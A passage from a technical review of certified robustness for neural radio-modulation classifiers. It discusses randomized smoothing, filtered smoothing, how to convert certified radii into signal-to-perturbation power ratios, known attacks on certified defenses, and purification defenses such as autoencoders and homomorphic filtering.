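| Copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on p_A (95% confidence) | Radius (95% confidence) | Radius (99.9% confidence) |
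|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.861 | 1.08σ | 0.55σ |
| 100 | 0.970 | 1.89σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9970 | 2.75σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99970 | 3.43σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999970 | 4.01σ | 3.81σ |

Going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 takes a hundred times the computation but increases the radius by about half. Cohen and colleagues certified ImageNet images using 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds per image. Prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

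### Twenty votes on a 64QAM signal

In 2020, Kim and colleagues published an early application of randomized smoothing to modulation classifiers in a paper on attacks over wireless channels. They trained VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a and measured its accuracy under attack at an SNR of 10 dB. In the first experiment, they added ten noisy copies of each training signal and varied the noise level σ.

Kim and colleagues found that training with σ = 0.001 or σ = 0.005 improved accuracy at every perturbation strength they tested. The smaller value worked better against weak perturbations and the larger one against strong ones. With σ = 0.01, the network resisted strong perturbations better but became more vulnerable to weak ones, and they conclude that too much noise degrades performance. Using more copies of each signal at σ = 0.001 also improved robustness but made training slower.

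They attribute the benefit partly to the size of the training set, which has fewer signals than the network has weights, so extra copies help even without an attack. The experiment shows that noise is a useful addition to the training data, but it does not establish a guarantee, because the receiver takes no vote. The paper does not state whether the attacker recalculated the perturbations for each retrained network. If the attacker reused the old ones, some of the improvement may come simply from the change in weights.

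Voting comes in at test time. Kim and colleagues took a network trained with 20 copies per signal and σ = 0.001, made 20 noisy copies of a perturbed signal, and gave two examples at 95% confidence:

- An attacker had perturbed a 64QAM signal to look like 16QAM. The network labeled 14 copies 64QAM and 6 copies 16QAM. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven 11.5% of the time, so the p-value is 0.115. This is above the limit of 0.05, and the classifier abstained, although the majority was right.
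- An attacker had perturbed another 64QAM signal to look like 8PSK. The network labeled all 20 copies 64QAM, and the classifier accepted this answer. The p-value is about 0.000002.

The paper describes the second result as certified with 95% confidence, but the result comes from the prediction procedure. The test shows that 64QAM is very probably the smoothed classifier's answer to the received signal. It does not show how much further an attacker could perturb the signal before the answer changed, and the paper reports no radius. The notation may add to the confusion, because the paper treats the coin's probability q as if it set the confidence level. The p-value of 0.115 actually comes from q = 0.5, the value Cohen and colleagues use.

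The 20 unanimous votes could have supported a certificate if a separate batch had first picked 64QAM as the class to test. With 95% confidence, the true vote share is at least 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861. Since Φ⁻¹(0.861) is about 1.08, the certified radius would be about 1.08σ, or 0.00108 for σ = 0.001. The 14 to 6 vote supports no certificate because the lower bound on its vote share is just under one half.

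With 20 copies and two competing classes, the leading class needs at least 15 votes to be predicted. A vote of 15 to 5 passes the test with a p-value of 0.041, but its certified radius is only about 0.11σ, so a prediction can pass the test with almost no certified robustness. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) combines smoothing with a low-pass filter and runs the certification procedure on radio signals, using 10,000 copies at 99.9% confidence.

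An attacker can also exploit abstention. When a transmitter is hiding its modulation from an eavesdropper, no answer is nearly as good as a wrong one. Suppose the leading class has a true vote share of 90%, so no perturbation below 1.28σ can change the smoothed classifier's answer. A perturbation of 0.6σ can still lower the share to 75%. If the classifier abstains when fewer than 15 of 20 copies vote for the leading class, its chance of abstaining then rises from about 1% to more than a third.

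### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate describes how stable an answer is, not whether it is correct. A program that always outputs "BPSK", for example, has an infinite radius. Certified accuracy therefore counts only signals that the classifier labels correctly. This check requires the true classes, which are known for a test set but not in the field, where a wrong answer can come with a large radius.

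The theorem also gives no protection against perturbations larger than R. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, used such perturbations to make classifiers return wrong labels with large certified radii. Their attack averages the loss over hundreds of noisy copies of an image and changes the image until nearly all the copies get the same wrong label. Penalties on sharp edges and color changes keep the perturbation hard to see, although its L2 norm is large. On CIFAR10 with σ = 0.5, the attacked images had an average radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for unmodified images. On ImageNet with the same σ, the attacked images had a smaller average radius than unmodified images, 0.38 compared with 0.61. The certificates are all technically true, since each describes only the area around the image the classifier received.

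Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness to changes within an L2 limit, while most FGSM and PGD attacks limit the change to each value separately. In a window of 256 values, a certified L2 radius of 1.08σ covers every possible change only up to 1.08σ/16, or 0.068σ, per value. Changes that are harmless to a human analyst can also have a large L2 norm. Rotating a signal's phase by 10 degrees moves every sample by 17% of its amplitude, and the total change may well exceed the radius.

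Attackers may also tamper with the training data. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) made imperceptible changes to training images of one class and left their labels correct. Training on these images reduced the average certified radius for that class by more than 30%, although the certificates remained valid for the poisoned network. Separate methods certify resistance to changes in the training data. They treat training and prediction as a single function and smooth it, for example against a limited number of flipped labels (*Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, 2020).

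The guarantee can also fail because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier that takes a single number as input and recognises the rounding traces left by adding noise to one particular number. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around that number, even though the answer changed at a distance of about 0.8. They designed this classifier to fail, and for ordinary image classifiers their corrected procedure gave almost the same radii as the standard one. The correction adds very little overhead when the input takes only a fixed set of values, as the output of a receiver's analog-to-digital converter does, so it should also work for radio.

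### Do certificates amount to security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security, mainly because a certificate does not show whether an input is clean or attacked. The current answer must be correct for the radius to be the distance to the nearest successful attack, which is how researchers often describe it. If an attack has already succeeded, the radius may instead measure the distance back to the right answer. Attacked inputs might tend to have smaller radii, but Cullen, Montague and colleagues treat this as a rule of thumb without theoretical support, and the CIFAR10 results of Ghiasi and colleagues contradict it.

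They also argue that certificates can help an attacker. An earlier paper from the same group, *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), describes an attack that uses the certified radius to choose its step size. While the classifier's answer is still correct, the attack moves just beyond the radius, because no smaller step can succeed. Once the answer is wrong, the attack can move back towards the original input by up to the wrong answer's radius without changing that answer. The attack found the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. The paper recommends keeping certificates and vote shares confidential.

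A final concern is that an organization may take "certified" to mean "secure" and drop other precautions, even though the certificate covers only one kind of perturbation up to a set size.

A certificate is useful even if the received signal has already been attacked. Suppose a receiver certifies a radius R around the signal it received, and the attacker's perturbation has an L2 norm below R. The original signal then lies within R of the received one, so the smoothed classifier would give the same answer for both. The certificate does not show whether an attack happened, but it guarantees that an attack of this size did not change the answer. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) define the use of certificates this way in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, and the position paper accepts that the guarantee holds if the attacker stays within the limit.

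The disagreement is therefore about whether a defender can know that limit. This is difficult for photographs, since a large change may be invisible. For radio, there is at least a physical basis for estimating it, because a distant jammer has limited power and a transmitter that perturbs its own signal must leave it readable for the intended receiver. A certificate is useful if R exceeds a realistic estimate of that limit, and comparing the two requires converting R into a power relative to the signal.

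The risk of helping the attacker is also less serious for a receiver that only listens, because it need not reveal its answers or radii. Keeping them secret does not help against a white-box attacker, who can calculate the radii from the stolen network. But even this attacker cannot change a certified answer with a perturbation inside the radius. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* finds smaller perturbations, but they are still outside the radius.

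Computation may be the harder obstacle in practice. Zargarbashi and colleagues use a smoothing baseline of 2,000 network evaluations per image. They propose a faster substitute for the certification step, tuned in advance on unlabeled clean examples. On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this reduced the total to 51 evaluations, 50 of them for the majority vote, but the share of images certified fell from 70% to 56%. A slower version, which runs the full certification whenever the substitute rejects an image, certified 72% with an average of 829 evaluations.

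The method that needs less computation gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the share of all inputs that it approves even though a perturbation has changed the answer, rather than covering each input separately. In this experiment, the limit was 5% on average. The tuning examples must also come from the same conditions as the clean inputs in use, which may be difficult in radio because conditions change from one location to the next.

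## How much attacker power do the published guarantees cover?

With its published settings, filtered randomized smoothing cannot guarantee a classifier's answer against perturbations stronger than about 29 dB below the signal. Such a perturbation has roughly 0.13% of the signal's power, whereas common test attacks use 1% to 3%. Comparing the two requires converting the certified radius, which is a distance in whatever units the samples use, into power, which is how attacker limits are expressed.

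### From a radius to a power ratio

For a window x with certified radius R, the certificate covers perturbations down to an SPR of

certified SPR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / R).

A lower certified SPR means a stronger guarantee. If R is a tenth of the window's norm, the certified SPR is 20 dB, and halving R raises it by 6 dB.

The signal's norm matters because researchers scale their signals differently. In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019), a transmitter perturbs its own signal to hide the modulation, and each 128-sample window has a squared norm of 128. On that scale, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 3 has an SPR of 11.5 dB. If the window had a norm of 1, the same perturbation would have nine times the signal's power.

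Signal length has the same effect as scale. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, certified one-second speech clips and five-second environmental sounds with the same noise. The median radius was 0.007996 for both, but the certified ratio was 83.98 dB for the speech clips and 90.97 dB for the environmental sounds. Both sets had the same average power, so the 7 dB difference comes entirely from the fivefold difference in length.

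### What a guarantee costs in noise

A defender can enlarge the radius by adding more noise, and the conversion above shows how much a given SPR requires. In a window of d real numbers, the smoothing noise has an average energy of dσ². The certified radius is σz, where z = Φ⁻¹(p_A) and p_A is the leading class's share of the votes. Replacing σ with R/z gives

SNR after smoothing = certified SPR + 20 · log₁₀ z − 10 · log₁₀ d.

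This SNR counts only the smoothing noise. The table shows its value for windows of 128 samples (d = 256) and 1,024 samples (d = 2,048).

| Certified SPR | d = 256, p_A = 0.999 | d = 256, p_A = 0.84 | d = 2,048, p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 15.7 dB | 5.9 dB | 6.7 dB |
| 25 dB | 10.7 dB | 0.9 dB | 1.7 dB |
| 20 dB | 5.7 dB | −4.1 dB | −3.3 dB |
| 15 dB | 0.7 dB | −9.1 dB | −8.3 dB |

To certify a short window against an attack 20 dB weaker than the signal, the network must classify 99.9% of noisy copies the same way at an SNR of 5.7 dB. Agreement on 84% of copies is enough if the SNR is lowered to −4.1 dB, where the noise is stronger than the signal. Noise already in the received signal makes both conditions harder to meet. For example, if the signal arrives at an SNR of 10 dB, smoothing at 5.7 dB leaves a total SNR of about 4 dB.

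Extra computing raises the SNR limit slightly, because z can grow only with the number of copies. At 99.9% confidence and with every copy in agreement, a 20 dB certificate on a short window allows an SNR of at most 3.7 dB with 1,000 copies, 6.0 dB with 10,000 and 7.5 dB with 100,000.

The smoothing noise in the 10,000-copy case is 14 dB stronger than the perturbation it protects against, so smoothing works only if the network tolerates random noise much better than calculated perturbations. VT-CNN2 meets this condition on average. Maroto and colleagues found that Gaussian noise needed about 28 dB more energy than an FGSM perturbation to cause a similar drop in its accuracy over many signals. But a certificate has a much stricter requirement, because it needs almost unanimous votes on one signal.

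For the same certified SPR, lengthening the window from 128 to 1,024 samples lowers the permitted SNR by 9 dB. The longer window also contains eight times as many symbols, which helps the classifier, but probably not by a full 9 dB for dense constellations, because the receiver does not know the symbols and cannot simply average the noise away. The speech clips of Park and colleagues are longer still, at 16,000 samples, and by the same formula a 20 dB certificate for one of them would require smoothing at about −12 dB SNR.

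### How filtered randomized smoothing works

Zhang and colleagues designed filtered randomized smoothing to reduce this drawback by using the difference in frequency content between radio signals and adversarial perturbations. They calculated the spectra of RML2016.10a windows with a 128-point Fourier transform, in which index 0 is the center frequency and index 64 the highest frequency. Most of the energy of clean signals at 18 dB SNR lay below index 15, while FGSM and PGD perturbations spread over a wider range. A low-pass filter should therefore remove more of the perturbation than of the signal.

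They chose a second-order Butterworth filter, which passes low frequencies almost unchanged and attenuates higher ones smoothly. At frequency index k, with cut-off index k_c and a gain of 1 at the center frequency, it multiplies power by

G²(k) = 1 / (1 + (k/k_c)⁴).

A higher-order filter would cut off more sharply but shift the waveform more in time. The published conference version by Zhang and colleagues lists how much power the filter removes at a cut-off of 5. The last column below shows the difference between the two losses.

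| Modulation | Signal power lost | Perturbation power lost | Change in SPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1.75 dB | 3.83 dB | +2.1 dB |
| QPSK | 1.59 dB | 3.37 dB | +1.8 dB |
| 64QAM | 1.63 dB | 2.51 dB | +0.9 dB |
| PAM4 | 1.65 dB | 1.77 dB | +0.1 dB |
| AM-SSB | 9.79 dB | 2.99 dB | −6.8 dB |
| Average of all 11 classes | 1.94 dB | 2.47 dB | +0.5 dB |

These gains are small. A perturbation with a flat spectrum would lose about 10.6 dB in this filter, but the measured perturbations lost only 2.5 dB, so more than half of their power was at the low frequencies that the signal uses. The rest was widely spread.

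AM-SSB, which transmits only one of the signal's two sidebands, is the exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their symmetric filter may damage a one-sided signal. A simpler explanation is that the AM-SSB windows contain no signal, as Maroto and colleagues report. The measured loss of 9.8 dB is close to the 10.6 dB expected for pure noise.

In post-smoothing filtering, the receiver adds the noise and then filters each noisy copy. The filter counts as part of the base classifier, so the formula for the radius R stays the same.

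In pre-smoothing filtering, the receiver filters the signal once and then adds the noise. The smoothing certificate then applies to the filter's output, and Zhang and colleagues carry it back to the input by dividing by the filter's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the filter can increase the distance between two signals:

R_pre = R / L.

For a linear filter, L is the largest gain at any frequency. The Butterworth filter with a center gain of 1 does not amplify any frequency, so L = 1 and R_pre = R. Neither order enlarges the radius for a given vote share. Halving the gain would double the calculated radius, but it would also halve the signal before noise is added, which has the same effect as doubling σ.

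Filtering the signal before smoothing gives extra protection against some perturbations. With a cut-off of 20, the filter passes only about a tenth of the amplitude at the highest frequency, so the classifier's answer stays the same under a perturbation at that frequency of up to about ten times R. An attacker avoids this added protection by keeping the perturbation within the signal's own band. *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2022) formulates an attack that searches, among the perturbations that fool the classifier within a per-value limit, for the one with the smallest share of energy outside the band.

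### Where a filter can help the guarantee

The filter can still improve the guarantee by raising p_A. Post-smoothing filtering removes part of the smoothing noise, which has a flat spectrum. A cut-off of 20 removes about 4.6 dB. In the 10,000-copy example, this would raise the SNR at the network's input from 6.0 dB to about 10.6 dB, minus any loss of signal power from the filter. With eight samples per symbol, an ideal filter no wider than the symbol rate could remove up to 9 dB.

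However, a filter adds no information, so filtering out high-frequency noise first changes little if the network has already learned to ignore it. Filtering is likely to help more with a small network such as VT-CNN2, whose short filters may not learn good low-pass filtering on their own.

Filtering before smoothing lacks this benefit because nothing removes the smoothing noise that the receiver adds afterward. The filter removes only natural noise from outside the signal's band.

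*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that applying a fixed filter after the noise preserves the certificate, because the filter treats the copies of the original and perturbed signals identically, but that discarding some of the copies can make the standard calculation wrong. Suppose a receiver discards nine of ten copies because the network is unsure about them, and 90% of the rest vote for QPSK. The standard formula needs QPSK's share of all copies, which is only 9%. In one of the paper's examples, using the share among the remaining copies gives a radius of 0.191, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.1. Counting the discarded copies in the total corrects the error. The standard calculation stays valid, however, if a fixed rule keeps only the copies within a convex region.

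### How far does the radio guarantee reach?

Zhang and colleagues certified VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a with post-smoothing filtering, using 10,000 noisy copies of each signal and 99.9% confidence. σ = 0.001 gave the best balance between certified accuracy and radius among the noise levels they compared. These settings limit the radius to 3.2σ, or 0.0032, even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label. Audio experiments by Park and colleagues, with the same number of copies and the same confidence, confirm this factor. Their median radius of 0.007996 is 3.2 times their σ of 0.0025.

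Converting 0.0032 into an SPR requires the norm of an RML2016.10a window. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues imply that their attack had an average SPR of 15.1 dB before filtering. They use L2 limits of 0.015 and 0.03 as examples in their spectral analysis. The norm must be about 0.085 if the limit was 0.015, or 0.17 if it was 0.03. O'Shea and West (2016) write in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* that they scaled each window to unit energy, but the attack results rule out the resulting norm of 1, which would give SPRs of about 36 and 30 dB at those limits.

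The smaller value is more likely. It fits a dataset in which each window's 128 sample magnitudes add up to 1, since a constant-amplitude signal would then have a norm of 1/√128, or 0.088. The differences in SPR between classes also support it, because under unit energy every class would have the same SPR for a perturbation of the same size. If the magnitudes add up to 1, noise has a norm about 1.05 dB higher than a constant-amplitude signal, because its amplitude varies. The unfiltered SPRs of AM-SSB, which is noise, and GFSK, which has constant amplitude, differ by 1.08 dB.

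| Window norm | Origin of the value | Best certified SPR for R = 0.0032 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.088 | Sample magnitudes add up to 1 | 28.8 dB |
| 0.17 | SPR of 15.1 dB at a limit of 0.03 | 34.5 dB |
| 1 | Unit energy, taken literally | 49.9 dB |
| 11.3 | Scale used in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* | 71.0 dB |

The best certified SPR is therefore about 29 dB, and it applies only to signals on which all copies agree. A 20 dB attack has 7.6 times the power this guarantee covers, and a 15 dB attack has 24 times. Maroto and colleagues consider 20 dB a sensible benchmark because it lowers accuracy substantially while the perturbation remains weak and hard to detect. The universal perturbations of Sadeghi and Larsson have SPRs of 10 to 20 dB, and the strongest halved VT-CNN2's accuracy.

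The covered perturbations are also weaker than natural noise. They are about 11 dB below the noise at an SNR of 18 dB, the highest in RML2016.10a, and about 18 dB below it at an SNR of 10 dB. Other published settings cover even less. For example, the 20 unanimous votes in Kim and colleagues' wireless experiment would support a certificate of about 38 dB on the same scale.

A certificate for 20 dB would need σ ≈ 0.0028, nearly three times the chosen value, and one for 15 dB would need σ ≈ 0.0049. This may be feasible for simple constellations with a good filter and a network trained for the noise, but it cannot work for every class. Perturbations at 25.3 dB can make a 64QAM signal and a 256QAM signal identical, so no classifier can certify both correctly against stronger attacks, whatever its noise level or number of copies.

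Zhang and colleagues plot certified accuracy against radius for several training methods at σ = 0.001. In the abstract and conclusion, they rank post-smoothing filtering above both plain smoothing and adversarial training. But when they discuss the curves, they say that plain smoothing consistently outperforms the other models, and claim only that post-smoothing filtering does better than adversarial training. The evidence that the filter improves certified accuracy is therefore weak.

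In the comparison with adversarial training, low certified accuracy does not show that a network is easy to attack, because a network that has never trained with Gaussian noise will tend to vote inconsistently on noisy copies. Zhang and colleagues mention radii of 0.01 and 0.02 when they define certified accuracy, but at σ = 0.001 and 10,000 copies, certified accuracy at those radii has to be zero.

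### The measured gains lie outside the guarantee

Zhang and colleagues report larger benefits under actual attacks. Training on filtered signals alone raised accuracy under FGSM and PGD by about 20% on average. The complete defense, which combines a filter with Gaussian noise, raised accuracy by 19.37% under FGSM and 18.21% under PGD. Adversarial training and plain noise training helped at a perturbation limit of 0.005 but not at larger limits, where the filtered defense still helped.

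None of these attacks falls within the certified radius. The FGSM limits used to tune the filter were 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, which correspond to SPRs of about 25, 19 and 13 dB. Even the smallest limit is more than one and a half times the maximum certified radius. The gains are therefore empirical measurements of robust accuracy.

The paper does not state that the attacker calculated the perturbations through the filter or averaged the gradient over the random noise. This omission matters because filtering alone does not easily explain the results at the chosen cut-off. Zhang and colleagues found that the filter removed a larger share of the perturbation than of the signal at cut-offs below 15, but similar shares of both above that. They chose 20 because it gave the highest accuracy under attack, although the filter should barely change the SPR at that cut-off.

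One possible explanation is that the perturbations were transfer attacks, crafted against the undefended network. The filter shifts the waveform in time, and training on filtered signals gives the network new weights, so the old perturbations no longer match the defended network well. The results would then be weak evidence of how the defense performs against an attacker who knows about it and places the perturbation's energy below the filter's cut-off.

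The reported gains may still be partly real. Filtering could help the network rely on signal features that are harder to disturb, and training with noise often gives some robustness. But the experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of a mismatch between the attack and the defended network.

Results from Wi-Fi sensing show that a certificate can seem to cover more attacker power than it does. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* tests classifiers that recognise people's activities from changes in the radio channel. On one laboratory dataset, smoothed classifiers had an average clean accuracy of 93.7% and a certified accuracy of 82.1%, with a mean radius of 0.59. Under a white-box attack at an SPR of 10 dB, their accuracy fell to 28.6%. On a dataset from homes and offices, certified accuracy was 39.1% and accuracy under attack was 22.5%.

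Certified accuracy exceeds accuracy under the 10 dB attack, which would be impossible if the certificates covered that attack. The certified radii must therefore be much smaller than the attack's perturbations. Each laboratory input contains 85,500 values, scaled to a variance of about 1, so its norm is typically about 292, and a radius of 0.59 corresponds to an SPR of about 54 dB. On the other dataset, inputs have 14,000 values and the mean radius is 0.49, which corresponds to an SPR of about 48 dB. Both conversions assume that the receiver adds the noise after scaling.

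The paper concludes that, of the defenses it tested, smoothing gives the strongest overall security. For activity recognition, the certificates do not support this conclusion anywhere near 10 dB. For identifying people, the smoothed classifiers kept at least 97.8% accuracy under the 10 dB attack, far beyond what their certificates guarantee. However, the attacker's task there was harder, because it had to force a specific wrong identity.

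### What the limit means over the air

A certificate's limit applies to the perturbation energy received in one window, not to the power the attacker transmits. A link budget connects the two by calculating received power, in decibels, as transmitted power plus both antenna gains minus path loss. In free space, path loss rises by 20 dB for each tenfold increase in distance.

Suppose a legitimate transmitter sends 100 mW and the receiver's certificate covers attacks that arrive at least 28.8 dB weaker than the signal. An attacker at the same distance with the same antenna is covered only up to 0.13 mW. At ten times the distance, the limit is 13 mW. A small handheld radio can exceed both limits. A directional antenna on the attacker's side lowers the limit, while walls between the attacker and the receiver raise it.

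An attacker whose average power is limited can still exceed the power that the certificate covers. An attacker who transmits during only one window in ten can use ten times as much power in that window for the same average. The defender therefore has to estimate the attacker's peak power.

Distance gives no protection when the transmitter perturbs its own signal to hide its modulation, because the signal and the perturbation travel the same path and their ratio hardly changes. The intended receiver limits how strong the perturbation can be, since it has to recover the data. In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, perturbations strong enough to lower average classification accuracy caused many bit errors for 16QAM and 64QAM. BPSK and CPFSK, a frequency modulation, resisted the perturbation best at 11.5 dB. A transmitter that uses a simple modulation may therefore tolerate perturbations far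 stronger than a 29 dB certificate covers.

Most receivers adjust their gain to keep the signal at a convenient level. If the receiver scales every window to the same norm before adding the smoothing noise, each certified radius corresponds to a fixed signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR), and changes in signal strength alone cannot affect the classification. The perturbation also affects the scaling, but at an SPR of 20 dB this changes the certified SPR by only about 0.01 dB.

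A slower gain control reacts to earlier samples, so an attacker could send a strong pulse just before the window to make the receiver turn its gain down. Cullen and colleagues point out that smoothing guarantees cover additive perturbations, whereas a change in gain multiplies the signal. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* notes that multiplying x by α has the same effect as adding (α − 1)x. A gain increase of 1 dB therefore amounts to a perturbation with an SPR of 18.3 dB. An increase of 0.3 dB amounts to one of 29 dB, which is nearly the largest perturbation that filtered randomized smoothing is guaranteed to withstand.

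The Wi-Fi paper also treats gain control as an obstacle for the attacker, because its steps are hard to differentiate, so the attacker cannot easily calculate the worst signal to transmit. A certificate should not depend on this difficulty. To extend the guarantee from the classifier's input to the antenna, the defender needs a limit on how much the receiver's earlier stages can enlarge the difference between two signals. This is the same calculation as dividing by L for the filter, but it must include the gain control's memory.

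If the receiver's gain control rescales each noisy copy before classification, the certified radius holds for the complete system, including the rescaling, but not for the network alone. The rescaling can also change how much noise the network receives.

Park and colleagues measured this on audio. Restoring each noisy clip's average power left the noise almost unchanged. Limiting the samples to values between −1 and 1, or restoring the clip's original peak, changed the waveform by 231 to 351 times as much as the noise alone. Much of this change was probably unrelated to the noise, since clips with an average power of 1 often exceed those limits even without noise. The limiting step reduced the share of clips that the classifier labeled correctly with a nonzero radius from 92.25% to 80.05% for speech and from 68.70% to 53.70% for environmental sounds.

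Smoothing a processed version of the signal raises a similar problem. Park and colleagues also added noise to log-mel features, which describe a sound's energy in different frequency bands on a logarithmic scale. On environmental sounds with σ = 0.02, this gave a certified accuracy of 68.42%, compared with 65.53% for noise added to the waveform. But the higher figure applies to changes in the features, which have no simple conversion into power at the microphone. For radio, a Fourier transform scaled to preserve energy leaves the radius and the SPR unchanged, but after taking the logarithm of the spectrum, the certified radius no longer corresponds directly to the attacker's power.

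## Can filters, autoencoders and generative models remove a perturbation?

Purification means processing a received signal to remove a perturbation before classification. The classifier needs no retraining. Purification often recovers accuracy when the attacker calculated the perturbation for an unprotected classifier. But it lowers accuracy on clean signals, and there is little evidence that it stops an attacker who knows about it.

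### A purifier has to guess the modulation

The purifier with the lowest average squared error outputs an average of all the clean signals that could have produced the received one, weighted by their probability. Grouped by modulation, this average is

x̂(r) = Σᵢ P(i | r) · E[x | r, i],

where r is the received signal, P(i | r) is the probability that its modulation is i, and E[x | r, i] is the average clean signal in that case. The best purifier therefore depends on the probability of each modulation, which is exactly what the classifier is supposed to find out.

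Suppose the constellations have an average power of 1 and a received I value is 0.39. The nearest 16QAM value is 0.316 and the nearest 64QAM value is 0.463. The purifier should move the received value close to the one that matches the modulation suggested by the rest of the window. If both modulations are equally likely, the best output is about 0.39, so the purifier leaves the value almost unchanged. If it wrongly favors one modulation, it makes an ambiguous signal look like a clear example of the wrong class.

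Purification cannot restore lost information, so it cannot separate 16QAM from 64QAM once a perturbation has made their received signals identical. It can help only when the received signal still contains enough information to identify the modulation but the classifier uses that information poorly, as ordinary networks often do.

Image researchers face a similar trade-off when they choose how much noise a diffusion purifier should add to drown out a perturbation. *NADD* (2026) explains that too much noise can make the network reconstruct an image of a different class, which limits existing purifiers against stronger attacks. Pei and colleagues prove that the added noise damages every frequency in the image, and that more noise does more damage.

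Losing fine detail is probably a bigger problem for radio signals than for images. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after losing some of its texture, but 64QAM and 256QAM differ only in fine detail.

### Autoencoders before and during use

An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses its input and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the compressed version. Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019) used one to pre-train a classifier in *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training*. They trained the autoencoder to reproduce radio signals, then copied the encoder's weights into a convolutional classifier of the same design. The receiver runs only the classifier, so this defense does not remove the perturbation from the signal.

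The encoder narrows from 2,048 values to 256. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues expected it to keep the main features of the waveform and drop the less important ones, which might make the classifier less accurate but harder to disturb.

They tested the method on BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16QAM signals from RML2018.01a. A conventionally trained network classified nearly 100% of clean signals correctly at SNRs above 14 dB, but FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowered its accuracy by 30% or more on average. If the signals have a power of 1, this perturbation corresponds to an SPR of 17 dB. Pre-training significantly reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it.

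The attacker knew the pre-trained network's weights and used them to calculate the perturbations, which makes this test stronger than many later ones. However, the main results use only single-step FGSM and four modulations, none denser than 16QAM. In a further test with perturbations calculated on a conventionally trained network, the pre-trained classifier still resisted the attack but was slightly less accurate on clean signals.

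Pre-training also made attacks harder to detect. A statistical test compared the classifier's output probabilities for 50 clean and 50 attacked signals. The test clearly separated the two groups for BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK after conventional training, but could not separate them for QPSK or 8PSK after pre-training.

A denoising autoencoder stays in the receiver and processes every signal before it reaches the main network. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues left this version to future work. *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (Sahay, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) built one for a different radio task, in which a network uses users' positions to set how much power a base station sends to each of them.

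The autoencoder is trained to map PGD-perturbed examples to their clean originals. It is also trained to reproduce clean examples, so that it learns to leave unattacked inputs unchanged.

Chen and Lu (2025) argue in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* that a purifier trained only on attacked images will tend to subtract a perturbation from clean images too, even though there is none to remove. An attacked image lies very close to the original, so the purifier shifts both in roughly the same way.

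Sahay and colleagues tested attackers who knew the power allocation network but not the autoencoder. They acknowledge that preprocessing defenses have proved ineffective for images, but argue that a radio attacker will rarely know every processing step at a base station. This assumption is reasonable for many attackers, but it means the defense relies partly on keeping the autoencoder secret.

All the autoencoder's layers are linear, so together they multiply the input by a single matrix and add a constant. An attacker who learned the secret matrix would need almost no computation to get exact gradients through the autoencoder.

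*Adversarial Example Detection and Restoration Defensive Framework for Signal Intelligent Recognition Networks* (Han, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses an autoencoder to restore attacked signals from the modulation classification dataset RML2016.10a. The framework first identifies the type of attack, then restores signals perturbed by optimization-based methods such as DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack. Restoration raised accuracy by more than 40%.

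These attacks are a fairly easy case for a purifier. They search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so the perturbed signal often lies just across the classifier's decision boundary, and a slight change may move it back. PGD usually keeps increasing the loss after the first error, which leaves the signal further inside the wrong class.

### Homomorphic filtering

A homomorphic filter takes the logarithm of a signal, applies an ordinary filter, and reverses the logarithm. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the filter can separate a slow disturbance that multiplies a signal from the signal's faster detail. For example, it can correct uneven lighting in photographs.

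*HFAD* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to modulation classification and points to high-frequency components as a fundamental source of the vulnerability. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HFAD as a method that suppresses high-frequency perturbations and also uses data augmentation. But an earlier version of the method, *Homomorphic Filtering Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, attenuates low frequencies instead.

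The two descriptions imply different effects on the signal. Most of the energy of clean RML2016.10a signals is at low frequencies, so attenuating those removes more of the signal than attenuating high frequencies would. It might still help if the classifier relies too heavily on easily disturbed low-frequency features, but by changing which features the classifier uses rather than by cleaning the signal.

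Taking the logarithm also does not separate the perturbation from the signal, because an attacker adds the perturbation instead of multiplying the signal by it. The logarithm magnifies changes to weak samples, too. Adding 0.07 to an amplitude of 1 raises its natural logarithm by 0.07, but adding 0.07 to an amplitude of 0.1 raises it by 0.53.

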